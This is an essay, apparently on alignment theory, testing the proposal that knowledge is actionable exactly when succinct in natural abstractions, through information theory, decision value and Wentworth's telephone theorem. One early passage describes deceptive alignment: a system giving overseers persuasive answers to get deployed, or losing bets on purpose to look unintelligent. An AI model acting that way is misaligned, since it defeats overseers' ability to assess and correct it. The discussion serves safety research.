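# Natural abstractions and actionable knowledge: is knowledge useful exactly when it can be described briefly?

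## The proposal and the question behind it

A natural abstraction is a summary of a system that stays informative far away from that system. For example, the temperature of a gas summarizes the positions and speeds of an enormous number of molecules in a single number, which is enough for most purposes on the other side of the room. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people want, are interested in such summaries because many kinds of learner, human and artificial, might settle on the same ones. Actionable knowledge is information that an agent holds in a form it could use to act better, given its limits of computation and access. In 2021, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the informal research on alignment, proposed that knowledge is actionable if and only if it is succinct when described in terms of natural abstractions.

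The comment was a reply to Alex Flint, an independent researcher who wanted to know what knowledge is physically. Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, describes a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving inside, and someone who points at one region of it and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. He asks what this claim means at the level of physics and how anyone could test it. He then generalizes the problem. The system might be a snapshot of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule, or just a list of numbers that changes from one step to the next. The observer knows nothing about how the knowledge might be encoded, where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, or what mechanism does any computing. The post opens Flint's six-part series *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), which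 by his own account reaches no final answer.

He still set strict terms for an answer. It had to give necessary and sufficient conditions, so that anything with goal-directed influence over the future would count as accumulating knowledge. It could not take "agent" or "computer" as a basic concept, though it could define them. He listed practical methods of detection as a non-goal, so a definition that nobody knew how to apply would have counted as a success.

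Flint was motivated by safety, and the working hypothesis was that an entity needs knowledge of its environment before it can have power over that environment. Engineers use large-scale search to find machine learning systems and have little idea how the resulting systems work inside, so they might deploy one with far more influence over the future than they expect. With a sound theory of knowledge, they might notice this before deployment, shut the system down when it starts to learn more than it should, or limit what it can learn from the start.

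His running example is a robot vacuum cleaner. If he unexpectedly found that it had acquired sophisticated knowledge of human psychology, he might switch it off. He would worry less if he found only that it had recorded some videos of people, even though someone could construct such knowledge from the data in them. He says the videos lack "action-readiness", and he reserves the word "knowledge" for what is both informative and action-ready, while granting that this may stretch ordinary usage. An accurate model of human psychology would still concern him even if the vacuum never used it.

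Asking the machine what it knows does not help, at least in the case that worries Flint most. A system that has come to understand its own training could give its overseers whatever answers persuade them to deploy it, a possibility that alignment researchers call deceptive alignment. The commenter, duck_master, had suggested judging what an agent knows about abstract matters by the odds it will accept on bets, and Flint agreed that this is a good measure where it is available. But a deceptive system may be willing to lose money now to look unintelligent, and act on what it knows later. So Flint wanted a definition that would let him look directly at the system's internals, though he conceded that this might be impossible.

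### Information in bits

duck_master's opening position was that knowledge of the world basically is mutual information, a measure that Flint had already rejected as a definition along with three others. Mutual information builds on entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a variable. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability P(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. Learned-Miller (2013), in *Entropy and Mutual Information*, works through a loaded die that shows 1 half of the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and 5 and 6 an eighth of the time each, and arrives at 1.75 bits, against about 2.58 for a fair die.

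Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Let X be the roll of a fair die and Y whether the roll is even or odd, a pair that Learned-Miller also uses. Six possible results (2.58 bits) shrink to three (1.58 bits), so the parity carries 1 bit about the roll. Two separate dice carry 0 bits about each other. Nothing in the formula depends on how hard it is to get from Y to X, and this is the feature that matters for the vacuum, whose videos may share a great many bits with the people in them.

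### The commenter's reply, step by step

In the first comment, duck_master defended mutual information by adding a level of description. The example was a rock whose surface has for years received photons that bounced off the Earth. As a quantum object, the rock carries traces of human affairs, and duck_master was willing to call that knowledge. The macroscopic rock, described only by its rough chemistry and largest fractures, carries no such traces because it is an abstraction of the quantum rock, and abstractions throw away everything except what is "useful at a distance". Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent on this view. duck_master answered that knowledge as a whole can't be absent, but knowledge of a particular fact can be, if the object has no relationship to that fact.

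Flint accepted that one could in principle learn about human affairs from the rock. But he said the same was true of the vacuum with its videos, and he wanted to know what an AI system can act on.

The second comment, which contains the proposal, starts over with a simpler definition. A thing has knowledge of a fact if it contains a sufficiently simple representation of that fact. The knowledge is actionable if the representation is so simple that an agent with access to it could, without much difficulty, take actions based on the fact. As an example of knowledge that isn't actionable, duck_master describes a computer that stores a cryptographic hash of everything it observes. A hash is a scrambled fingerprint of data that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The computer has knowledge of the world under the looser definition, but nobody can act on it without breaking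 the hashes.

duck_master then returns to the vacuum. If its internal representation of human psychology consists only of video recordings, the representation is complex and the vacuum cannot act on it. If the representation is a compact program that simulates a human mind faithfully, the vacuum can. From this case duck_master moves to the general statement. The vacuum's knowledge is actionable if and only if it has a succinct representation of the natural abstraction "human psychology", and in a parenthesis the comment extends this to all knowledge, which is "actionable iff it's succinct when described in terms of natural abstractions". Finding out whether the vacuum's knowledge is simple enough, the comment adds, is essentially a matter of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

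Flint welcomed the emphasis on actionability but doubted that simplicity alone could explain it. His counterexample was a record of the moon's path over many nights, carved into a piece of wood. He wrote that the carving is a very simple representation but does not contain actionable knowledge in the way that a textbook on Newtonian mechanics does, even when the textbook takes a less simple form, such as a PDF on a computer.

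duck_master did not answer in the thread, so the proposal has stayed at the length of a parenthesis. It is an intuition and presents itself as one. The sentence about the vacuum begins with "My intuition also suggests", and the general version comes with the remark that it "might be generalizable". There is no theorem behind it and no definition of "succinct". There is also a small slip between the two versions. In the vacuum case the natural abstraction is the thing that the machine represents, whereas in the general statement natural abstractions are the vocabulary in which somebody describes the machine's knowledge. A system could pass one test and fail the other, for instance by holding a compact model of human psychology in a code that has no short translation into any vocabulary people share. The general version is the more ambitious of the two, and it is the one meant by "the proposal"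 from here on.

### What the word "natural" brings in

The proposal relies heavily on natural abstractions, but the comment says little about them beyond the phrase about usefulness at a distance. Two further notions from probability theory make that phrase more precise.

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one reveals nothing more about the other. Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and somebody picks one at random and flips it twice. A head on the first flip raises the chance of a head on the second from 50% to 82%, but for someone who knows it is the 90% coin, the chance is 90% whatever the first flip showed. The mutual information between the flips is about 0.32 bits, and it falls to zero once the coin is known.

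A latent variable is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Here, the latent variable is which coin came out of the drawer, and the flips give evidence about it. After one head, the probability that it is the 90% coin rises from 50% to 90%, and after two heads it rises to nearly 99%.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses an example similar to the coin. Its standard example of a latent variable is the unknown bias of a die, which makes many rolls independent of one another once it is known. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium does the same for chunks of the gas that are far apart. In these terms, a good summary of a system leaves the system's remaining details independent of what happens far away, so someone who has the summary can forget those details and still predict the distant parts just as well.

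The clearest statement of the hope that natural abstractions are useful for action comes from a discussion under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, a post by John Wentworth, who developed the idea of natural abstractions. A commenter suspected a connection between natural abstractions and the idea that most goals give an agent reason to care about the same aspects of most systems. Wentworth agreed, replying that natural abstractions are the information relevant to many different things in many different places, and are therefore likely to be relevant to whatever a particular agent cares about. This argument is reasonable, but it shows only that natural abstractions are likely to be relevant, while the proposal claims an "if and only if". It also doesn't address the length of a description or the work an agent has to do before it can use one.

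### Two claims, and what they leave open

The "if and only if" packs together two claims that can fail separately:

- **Succinct implies actionable.** If what a system knows has a short description in natural abstractions, then an agent that holds it could act on it.
- **Actionable implies succinct.** If an agent could act on what it holds, then that knowledge has a short description in natural abstractions.

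A short description that nobody can use would refute "succinct implies actionable". Refuting "actionable implies succinct" takes a skill or a body of information that works well but has no short description in the required vocabulary. The distinction matters in practice for anyone in Flint's position. Suppose an inspector opens up the vacuum, searches for compact descriptions in terms of natural abstractions, and raises the alarm on finding one about people. If the knowledge is succinct but not actionable, the alarm is false, and the inspector wastes some time and may discard a good vacuum cleaner. But the inspector would miss actionable knowledge that isn't succinct, and so declare a dangerous machine safe. Flint would have more reason to fear this second error, since his whole purpose was to catch knowledge that nobody expected.

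Neither claim is precise enough to test, partly because duck_master does not say to whom the knowledge has to be useful. The proposal refers only to "an agent with access to this information", and agents differ in what they want and what they can compute. A person who could reverse the hashes would find the computer's log very useful. Naturalness does not settle the question either, since Wentworth notes that a prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator would probably never use the abstraction of snow. In the same thread as the proposal, Flint granted that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but he asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from outer space and an alien artifact that records deep facts about the universe in a form any intelligent species could decode.

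The comment also doesn't specify the language of the description, and a description's length depends on the language it is written in. duck_master cannot have meant a plain count of symbols, because a typical hash is only a few hundred bits long, and the comment uses a hash as its example of something no one can act on. Natural abstractions are supposed to supply the right language. To do so, they would have to form a definite vocabulary, with a rule for how much each term adds to a description's length, and the comment provides neither.

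The inspector must also choose a level at which to describe the machine, and the proposal gives no rule for choosing. The memory chip in the vacuum can be described as a pattern of electric charges, as a long list of numbers and, perhaps, as a model of the people who live in the house. Knowledge that takes one line to state at the last of these levels may take billions of symbols at the first. duck_master had made the rock's knowledge depend on the level of description from the start, and the proposal keeps that dependence.

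## What makes knowledge actionable

To test whether knowledge is actionable exactly when it is succinct, we need a definition of "actionable" that doesn't mention succinctness. The proposal offers little help, but Flint tried four similar definitions in his series, since by "knowledge" he meant information that is ready to act on. The counterexamples to his definitions are therefore good tests for any account of actionable knowledge.

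### Four definitions and the cases against them

The simplest idea is that a region holds knowledge when it resembles the thing it is about, but this fails for a map in computer memory. Resemblance works for a paper chart drawn by a ship's crew, because an observer can compare the chart with the coastline. Flint describes a mechanical way to do this for pictures, by converting images of the map and the territory to grayscale and checking whether the brightness of a pixel in one helps predict the brightness of the matching pixel in the other. The computer file may be just as accurate as the paper chart, but the electric charges that store it look nothing like a coast, and nobody could spot the relationship from a single snapshot of the machine.

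Mutual information avoids this problem because it counts any reliable relationship, however the information is encoded. It requires a probability distribution rather than a snapshot, so Flint imagines setting up his shipping container many times, with an object in a different place each time, and letting a computer with a camera find the object and store its location. Over many runs, an observer could detect that the memory varies with the location, even without knowing that the thing is a computer. But the light that reaches the camera also reaches the computer's case, where each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, so the case also shares a great deal of information with the object's location. A rock orbiting the Earth picks up traces of human affairs in the same way.

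Self-knowledge is another difficulty for measuring knowledge by mutual information. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor is surely learning something. But the mutual information between a variable and itself is the variable's entropy, so by this measure the computer has perfect knowledge of itself before it starts.

Two commenters tried to defend mutual information. One expected the effect to disappear at coarser precision, because the traces on the case depend on very subtle differences, whereas the record in memory survives a lot of blurring. This is close to duck_master's distinction between the quantum rock and the macroscopic rock, and it identifies a real difference between the memory and the case. But it makes the answer depend on how precisely an agent can measure, and one with a good enough microscope could still learn from the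 case.

The other commenter compared the traces to a one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining each bit with a random bit. Let A be the message bit, B a fair coin flip, and C a bit that equals 1 exactly when A and B differ. Then C on its own carries 0 bits of information about A. The traces on a rock likewise depend on many influences besides the object's location, so someone who is uncertain about those influences may learn almost nothing about the location. The comparison is correct for a single fact, but Flint's definition concerns mutual information with the whole environment. C still carries 1 bit about A and B together, so the rock's mutual information with the environment stays high as long as the environment includes the other influences.

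In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, the fourth post of the series, Flint tries to exclude the microscopic traces directly. A digital abstraction layer is a way of grouping the detailed configurations of a system so that knowing the system's current group is enough to predict its next group. In a memory cell, the configurations are the possible arrangements of electrons, and there are two groups, "high" and "low". Someone who knows the group of every cell in a computer can work out what the machine will do next without knowing where any electron is. In DNA, the groups are the four bases, so each position holds two bits, although there are many more ways to arrange the atoms. Most groupings don't have this property. For example, if you group the configurations of the Game of Life by whether each row contains an odd or even number of live cells, the current group doesn't determine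 the next one.

Flint then considers defining knowledge as the mutual information between the groups in one region and the detailed configuration of the whole system. This definition still covers genes and computer memory, and it excludes the photon traces on the case. It fails on a data recorder. A computer that merely saves every image from its camera has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as one that turns the images into a model. Exchanging the recordings for the model could therefore never count as a gain in knowledge, which Flint finds strange. The obstacle is a theorem known as the data processing inequality. If X is some data, Y is anything else, and t is any computation on the data, then

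I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

A commenter added, and Flint agreed, that digital abstraction layers don't solve the problem of self-knowledge either. The detailed configuration determines the group, so the mutual information between the two is again just an entropy, in this case the group's.

The remaining option was to look at what an agent does with its information. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, begins with a computer that scans the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to transmit its message once. At first, it has a fairly good chance of succeeding wherever the satellite is. As it settles on an estimate of the satellite's position, its chance of success falls for every position except the estimated one. Flint finds this counterintuitive, since people usually think of knowledge as making an agent more flexible.

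Flint turns the observation into a test with a go-kart. The kart's computer uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn and plans accordingly. If we freeze the world just as the kart enters a right turn, swap in a left turn, and let time run again, the kart will handle the new turn worse than if the turn had been a left all along, because it has already partly committed to going right. A cruder kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects its course, so the swap makes no difference to it. Flint calls the swap "kidnapping" the agent. He proposes to repeat the test with many similar environments and to measure knowledge by how much worse the kidnapped agent does than if it had been in the new environment from the start. This measure works well for the data recorder. If the crude kart saves all its sensor readings to a hard drive, it has more mutual information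 with the track than the planning kart does, but kidnapping still doesn't change how it drives.

The test fails when a ship's crew maps a coastline accurately but the ship sinks with the crew and the map before anyone has used it. The test detects no knowledge because nobody's actions depended on the map, yet a visitor aboard could have watched the crew draw it. One commenter didn't see much of a problem with this, so Flint offered a harsher version in which the crew doesn't know that the ship is heading into a storm that is certain to destroy it. He would still say that the crew had knowledge and lost it. His worry about the robot vacuum also didn't depend on whether it used its knowledge.

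Charlie Steiner, another commenter, suggested that people count the map as knowledge because they expect nearby agents to be able to read maps. A definition based only on the map's atoms would then give odd results in some cases unless it also included a model of who might read the map. This seems right, though it brings agents back into the definition.

### What a signal is worth

John Wentworth also commented on the go-kart post, and his suggestion leads to a much more precise account. He imagines an agent that chooses an action for every possible state of the world, subject to constraints, whereas people usually picture an agent choosing its action as a function of its information. In Wentworth's version, missing information is one of the constraints. A medieval smith might like to treat iron differently depending on its composition, but if he cannot distinguish two compositions, he has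 to treat both the same way. A piece of paper with different symbols on it for different compositions relaxes this constraint, provided that the smith can act differently depending on the symbols.

This fits a standard model in economics. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, describes an agent's information as a partition, which divides the possible states of the world into groups. The agent learns only which group contains the true state. In these terms, Wentworth's constraint is that the smith must take the same action in every state in a group. A useful signal splits a group in which he would prefer different actions in different states.

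To put a number on this, let s be the state of the world, a the agent's action, u(a,s) the utility that results, and y the signal. The value of the information is

E_y[ max_a E[u(a,s) | y] ] − max_a E[u(a,s)].

The first term is the average result for an agent that reads the signal, updates its beliefs, and picks the best action. The second is the result of the best single action without the signal. The difference is never negative for an agent that reasons correctly, because it can always ignore the signal.

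Suppose a flood has destroyed one of two bridges, with equal probability. A driver earns $100 if she heads for the bridge that is still standing and nothing otherwise. She can also take a long detour through the hills, which always earns her $60. Without information, picking a bridge earns her $50 on average, so she takes the detour. An accurate report about which bridge is down carries 1 bit and raises her earnings from $60 to $100, so it is worth $40.

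If the report reaches her through a friend who mixes up the bridges 10% of the time, it carries about 0.53 bits and she can expect $90 by following it. The report has lost almost half of its bits, but its value has fallen by only a quarter, to $30. If the friend is right just 55% of the time, the report carries about 0.007 bits. Following it would earn her only $55 on average, so she takes the detour whatever the friend says, and the report's value is zero.

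Both friends pass on what economists call a garbling of the original report, a version that someone could produce from the report alone by adding noise or leaving things out. According to the version of David Blackwell's 1953 theorem in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), a signal Q is a garbling of a signal P if and only if every Bayesian decision maker, in every decision problem, can do at least as well with P as with Q. The first direction holds because anyone who has P can garble it herself and then follow whatever strategy she would have used with Q. The other direction means that if Q is not a garbling of P, Q is more useful than P in at least one decision problem.

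Blackwell's theorem orders signals by usefulness without reference to any particular goal. But it leaves many pairs unranked, so *Weighted Garbling* (2024) introduces a looser ordering. Suppose 20 pebbles lie on the riverbank, each equally likely to have its dark or light side up, and a second report lists which side of each is up. This report carries 20 bits but is useless to the driver. Someone who had bet on the pebbles would much prefer it to the report about the bridges. Neither report is a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank them, even though the pebble report carries 20 times as many bits. As *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains, the amount of information isn't all that matters to a decision maker.

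Restricting the range of problems makes it possible to compare more signals. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) contrasts Blackwell's ordering with Erich Lehmann's, which covers only problems where the states and actions have a natural order and higher actions pay off better in higher states, such as deciding how high to build a flood wall. Lehmann's ordering ranks more pairs of signals because one signal has to be at least as useful as the other on fewer problems. An account of actionable knowledge can therefore consider usefulness for a class of goals, rather than only for one goal or for all goals.

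### Information that a limited reader can extract

The value formula has a serious gap because it assumes that the agent can work out everything that follows from the signal, however long that takes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) start from a similar complaint about information theory in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. If an army intercepts the enemy's encrypted messages, they have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal those plans, but they may be worthless to an army with ordinary computers.

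Their remedy is to specify which predictions the reader is able to make. Let V be a set of prediction rules, each of which takes the data x, or no data at all, and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The set has to satisfy a technical condition called optional ignorance, which ensures that the reader can always disregard the data. The uncertainty that remains for the reader is the average surprise under the best rule in the set:

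H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[x](y) ].

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a reader without data, and the usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear rules with a fixed, bell-shaped error, usable information is proportional to the R² of linear regression. Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. If h is a hash function, a reader with realistic computing power can extract far more information about h(X) from X than about X from h(X).

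duck_master's computer, with its log of hashes, is in this position. But a hash hides its input only when there are too many possible inputs to try. If the computer had hashed only the name of the fallen bridge, anyone who knew the hash function could hash both bridges' names and see which one matched.

The main difference from mutual information is that processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. Let X be an encrypted text, t the decryption, Y some label that a reader wants to predict from the text, and V a class of programs that process ordinary language. Then

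I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0.

This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, which holds for readers who could have done the decryption themselves and so gain nothing when someone else does it. The programs in V cannot decrypt anything, so decryption gives them information they couldn't otherwise use. Xu and colleagues make the same point about images. No function of the pixels can have more mutual information with the label "cat" than the pixels do, but machine learning relies on finding functions that make the label easier to predict.

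The definition based on digital abstraction layers did not distinguish total information from usable information. A model of human behavior derived from a thousand hours of video contains no information about people that the video lacks, but it can contain far more usable information for a planner with a few seconds to decide. Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a neural network may encode a variable so nonlinearly that the total information is high but the usable information is low.

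The measure is an average over many cases, and it depends on the reader. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls it an "observer-relative" generalization of Shannon's information and also uses a version for single cases, which is negative when a model would have predicted the case better by ignoring the input. This would happen to the satellite tracker if its observations happened to point to the wrong part of the sky.

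### The bridges, the pebbles and the cipher

Now suppose the report about the bridges arrives encrypted. The sender has used a public-key scheme, in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a private key can decrypt, and has added random padding so that the same message looks different each time. Without the padding, the driver could encrypt both possible reports herself and compare them with the ciphertext. With it, the ciphertext is still consistent with only one report, so a driver with unlimited computing power could find the answer by trying every possible padding, but the actual driver can't do that with a phone in the ten minutes she has.

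The value formula needs a small change to cover her situation. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) describes the usefulness of a signal in a decision problem by the highest expected utility that any decision rule can achieve with it, where a decision rule assigns an action to each reading of the signal. For a limited agent, one can take the maximum over only those rules that the agent is able to carry out. If C is the set of these rules, including the ones that ignore the signal, the value becomes

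max over r in C of E[u(r(y),s)] − max_a E[u(a,s)].

If C contains every possible rule, this is the original formula. The rows below show the four cases. The bits in each row are about the subject of the report (the bridges or the pebbles).

| Report | Mutual information | Usable information for the driver | Value with unlimited computing | Value to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges, plain text | 1 bit | 1 bit | $40 | $40 |
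| Pebbles, plain text | 20 bits | 20 bits | $0 | $0 |
| Bridges, encrypted | 1 bit | about 0 bits | $40 | about $0 |
| Bridges, encrypted, and she has the key | 1 bit | 1 bit | $40 | $40 |

Mutual information and the ordinary value formula both score the encrypted report the same as the plain one. Usable information distinguishes the two reports, but it gives the pebbles 20 bits because it doesn't depend on what the driver wants. Only the last column matches the ordinary sense of whether she can act on what she has, and computing it requires both her goal and her limits.

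The two measures are still closely related. Suppose the driver must announce a probability for each possible state, and her payoff is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one. If C is the set of prediction rules available to her, the modified value formula gives exactly the usable information. So usable information is the value of a signal to a limited agent whose only task is to predict well.

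### A goal that comes with the system

The value formula needs a utility function, which is hard to supply for Flint's shipping container because nobody knows whether there is an agent inside, let alone what it wants. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, offer a substitute that applies to any physical system. They ask whether the information helps the system keep existing.

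They divide the world into a system and its environment and choose a timescale. They define the system's viability as the negative entropy of its possible states at the end of that time. The idea is that a living thing has to stay within a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take, and it can't do so reliably if its entropy is high. Next, they scramble the correlations between the system and its environment at the start, let both run forward, and compare the resulting viability with what it would have been without the scrambling. They call the loss the viability value of the information.

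For instance, swapping rocks between fields would not make them crumble any faster over the next year, so any correlations they had with their fields did almost nothing to preserve them. Hurricanes moved to different stretches of warm ocean would also carry on much as before, at least for an hour. But birds that remember where they hid food would be more likely to die if they were moved to a random forest.

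Kolchinsky and Wolpert find out which part of the information matters by scrambling as much of it as they can without reducing viability. The part that remains is the semantic information. Suppose a system has 1 bit of information about which of two places contains food, and another 1,000 bits that make no difference to its survival. Its mutual information with the environment is 1,001 bits, but its semantic information is 1 bit.

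They also simulate an agent that starts in the middle of five locations in a row and knows which one contains food. Knowing the exact location takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The agent can eat any food within one step, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle locations. Merging these leaves three groups with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which gives about 1.37 bits of semantic information. Scrambling everything the agent knows about the food's location would reduce its viability by about 22.1 bits, roughly 9.5 times the 2.32 bits it knew.

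Viability value can also be negative, unlike the value of information for an agent that reasons correctly. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims the other way, so scrambling its information would help it.

Of all these measures, semantic information comes closest to what Flint asked for, since one can apply it to a rock without first deciding whether the rock is an agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist still has to choose the viability function, but they argue that survival is a precondition for almost any other goal and that one might eventually derive the function from the physics. A more serious problem here is that a lot of useful information has no bearing on survival. The driver will live whichever road she takes, so the report about the bridges would have almost no semantic information for her.

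Moving the birds to another forest is also much like kidnapping the go-kart, and this test has the same problem with the ship. If the storm is certain to sink the ship, scrambling the relationship between the map and the coast doesn't change how the voyage ends, so the map has a viability value of zero. An unused model of human psychology would also score zero.

### A working definition

The sunken ship is a problem for any measure based only on what an agent actually does or what happens to it. The natural solution is to treat actionability as a disposition, like solubility. Salt in a dry jar is soluble because it would dissolve in water, even if nobody ever adds any. **Information is actionable for an agent, over a range of tasks, to the extent that the agent, with the computation and access it has, could do better at those tasks by using the information than it could without it.** The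 modified value formula measures this for each task, where C is what the agent can compute and y is what it can access.

While the ship is afloat, the crew can read the map on board and would sail more safely along that coast with it than without it. The map is therefore actionable for them over the range of tasks that involve sailing along that coast, even if the storm is already on its way. The storm first takes away the occasion to use the map, and later the access to it. Once the map is on the seabed, it is no longer actionable for sailors on the surface, though it may be for a diver if the ink is still legible. So Flint can say, as he wanted to, that the crew had knowledge and lost it.

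This works only because the range of tasks includes voyages that the crew will never make. If the range contained only what the crew will do before they drown, the map would have no value and the ship would again be a counterexample. If it contained every conceivable task, almost everything would be actionable, including the list of pebbles, since somebody might bet on them. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to state a range, and should choose it to suit their purpose. An inspector worried about manipulation would choose tasks such as persuading people or predicting their reactions, and the vacuum's model of human psychology would then count as actionable even if the vacuum had only ever cleaned floors.

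Under this definition, knowledge can also be more or less actionable. Flint compares a chemistry textbook with the journal papers behind it, the raw data behind the papers, and the apparatus and materials that produced the data. At each step back, one can answer more questions in principle, but each answer takes more effort. The textbook is actionable for a student who has an afternoon to find out how to make a certain molecule, but the raw data isn't. Both may be actionable for a large research team with several years. Similarly, recordings that are harmless in a simple machine could be close to actionable in one that can learn from them quickly.

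This definition gives up one of Flint's original conditions, because it refers to an agent, and nobody has defined an agent in terms of physics. Knowledge then depends on the agent but is still objective, just as it is an objective fact that salt dissolves in water and not in oil. The definition also distinguishes Flint's alien artifact from an ordinary rock, because the artifact is actionable for a very wide range of agents and tasks, while the rock is actionable only for agents with extraordinary instruments and computing power.

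## Natural abstractions: what survives at a distance

A four-liter jug of air holds about 10²³ molecules. A complete description would list the position and velocity of every one, but someone across the room doesn't need that list to know whether the jug is about to burst. If the jug is airtight and well insulated, the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume are enough to work out the pressure and temperature, now and next week. Almost everything else about the gas soon stops helping with predictions. Each molecule collides several billion times a second, and every collision magnifies small differences in direction, so a tiny error in the starting positions makes the predicted paths worthless within a moment. Collisions don't change the total energy or the number of molecules, so these quantities still help predict the gas's behavior long afterwards.

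duck_master's phrase "useful at a distance" refers to information of this kind. The distance can be in space or in time, and it can also be a number of causal steps. Two oaks in forests a thousand kilometers apart have very similar DNA because both inherited it from a common ancestor through a long series of copies, so someone who sequences one of them learns a lot about the other. Wentworth has pointed out that this depends on there being other trees. If the Earth blew up and only one tree survived, much of its genetic sequence would predict nothing about anything far away, and the sequence would no longer be a natural abstraction.

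Wentworth's early post *What is Abstraction?* starts from a more general definition, in which an abstraction throws away information about a system but keeps what people need to answer some set of questions. A street map of New York leaves out the potholes and water mains, but people can still use it to find the shortest way from Times Square to Central Park. Wentworth noticed that this definition lets anything be an abstraction of anything else, because people can always pick the questions it happens to answer. He therefore used the word "natural" for cases where many questions about a system require roughly the same information. He considered this a property of the world itself, but a commenter objected that ideas exist only in minds.

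We can treat questions about things far from the system as the relevant ones, without first asking what anybody wants. It is debatable whether this removes the dependence on goals.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts. The first, which concerns only the world, is that for most systems, a summary that is tiny compared with the system contains nearly all the information about it that is relevant far away. The second is that many kinds of learner discover and use these summaries. The third is that the summaries match the concepts people use in daily life and science.

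Some of these parts could be true without the others. The world might have compact summaries that learners mostly overlook, or learners might settle on summaries that no human has thought of. The third part would be the most useful to alignment researchers, because if it also holds for AI systems, people could recognize the concepts that a system uses internally. Finding out how far it holds requires experiments on trained networks.

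The argument for the second part is that learners have limited memory and mostly need to predict the same things. A mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction. It can ignore how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise wipes out the effects of those movements before they reach the mouse. The same is true for any other animal the cat might chase.

Wentworth also thinks the possible summaries are roughly discrete. Consider a gear that rotates at speed ω and has temperature T. A learner could track only the single number ω^α T^β, and varying α and β would give a continuous range of slightly different summaries. According to the hypothesis, learners use the speed and the temperature themselves and ignore the mixtures. Wentworth sees support for this in how people learn words. Someone who has heard "snow" a few times uses it for the right things, which would be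 very hard if the word could refer to any of countless slightly different concepts.

Human cultures provide some evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all minds end up with the same concepts. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia keep track of a voyage by picturing a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was a refuge for emergencies, although it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators had great difficulty with bird's-eye charts, even though both groups had the same practical problem of getting from one island to another. The case is weaker evidence against the claim that minds draw on a common stock of abstractions and can learn the ones they lack when they need them, which is closer to what Wentworth defends. The anthropologists eventually worked out the system, but they needed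 far more than a few examples.

### The telephone theorem

Wentworth's telephone theorem takes its name from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is that a certain candidate won an election and wore a red tie. There are two candidates and two possible colors, and all four combinations are equally likely, so the message carries 2 bits. Each player repeats the winner correctly but has a 10% chance of switching the color. The first listener has 1.53 bits of information about the original message, the second has 1.32, the fifth 1.08, and the tenth 1.01. The amount keeps falling toward 1 bit, which is the identity of the winner.

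The players form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends on the earlier ones only through the state just before it:

X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …

By the data processing inequality, information about the source can't increase along the chain:

I(X₀;X₁) ≥ I(X₀;X₂) ≥ I(X₀;X₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

A sequence that never rises and never drops below zero has to level off. Far enough along, the loss between step t and any later step t+k is therefore as small as one likes. There is another way to write this loss. Anyone who knows Xₜ learns nothing more about the source from Xₜ₊ₖ, and it follows that

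I(X₀;Xₜ) − I(X₀;Xₜ₊ₖ) = I(X₀;Xₜ | Xₜ₊ₖ).

The right-hand side is the information that the earlier state would add for someone who already knows the later one. When it is close to zero, observers at the two steps would assign nearly the same probabilities to every possible source:

P(X₀|Xₜ) ≈ P(X₀|Xₜ₊ₖ).

Each observer's probabilities summarize the state at that step, and far along the chain this summary hardly changes from one step to the next. A conserved quantity therefore carries whatever information survives indefinitely. In the game, consecutive players far down the line are certain about the winner and give each color a probability of about 50%. The quantity may change form along the way. For example, the message would still identify the winner if one player translated it into French.

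We can apply the theorem to the jug by imagining a series of ever larger closed surfaces around it. Any influence the jug has on the other side of the room must pass through each surface in turn, so the surfaces form a chain, and only information that gets through all of them can matter at a great distance.

The theorem doesn't determine how much survives. If every player had a perfect memory, the whole message would get through, however long it was. If every player had some chance of mixing up even the winner, nothing would survive in the long run. The claim that only a few quantities persist in our universe goes beyond the theorem, and the evidence for it comes from physics and everyday experience.

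### Natural latents

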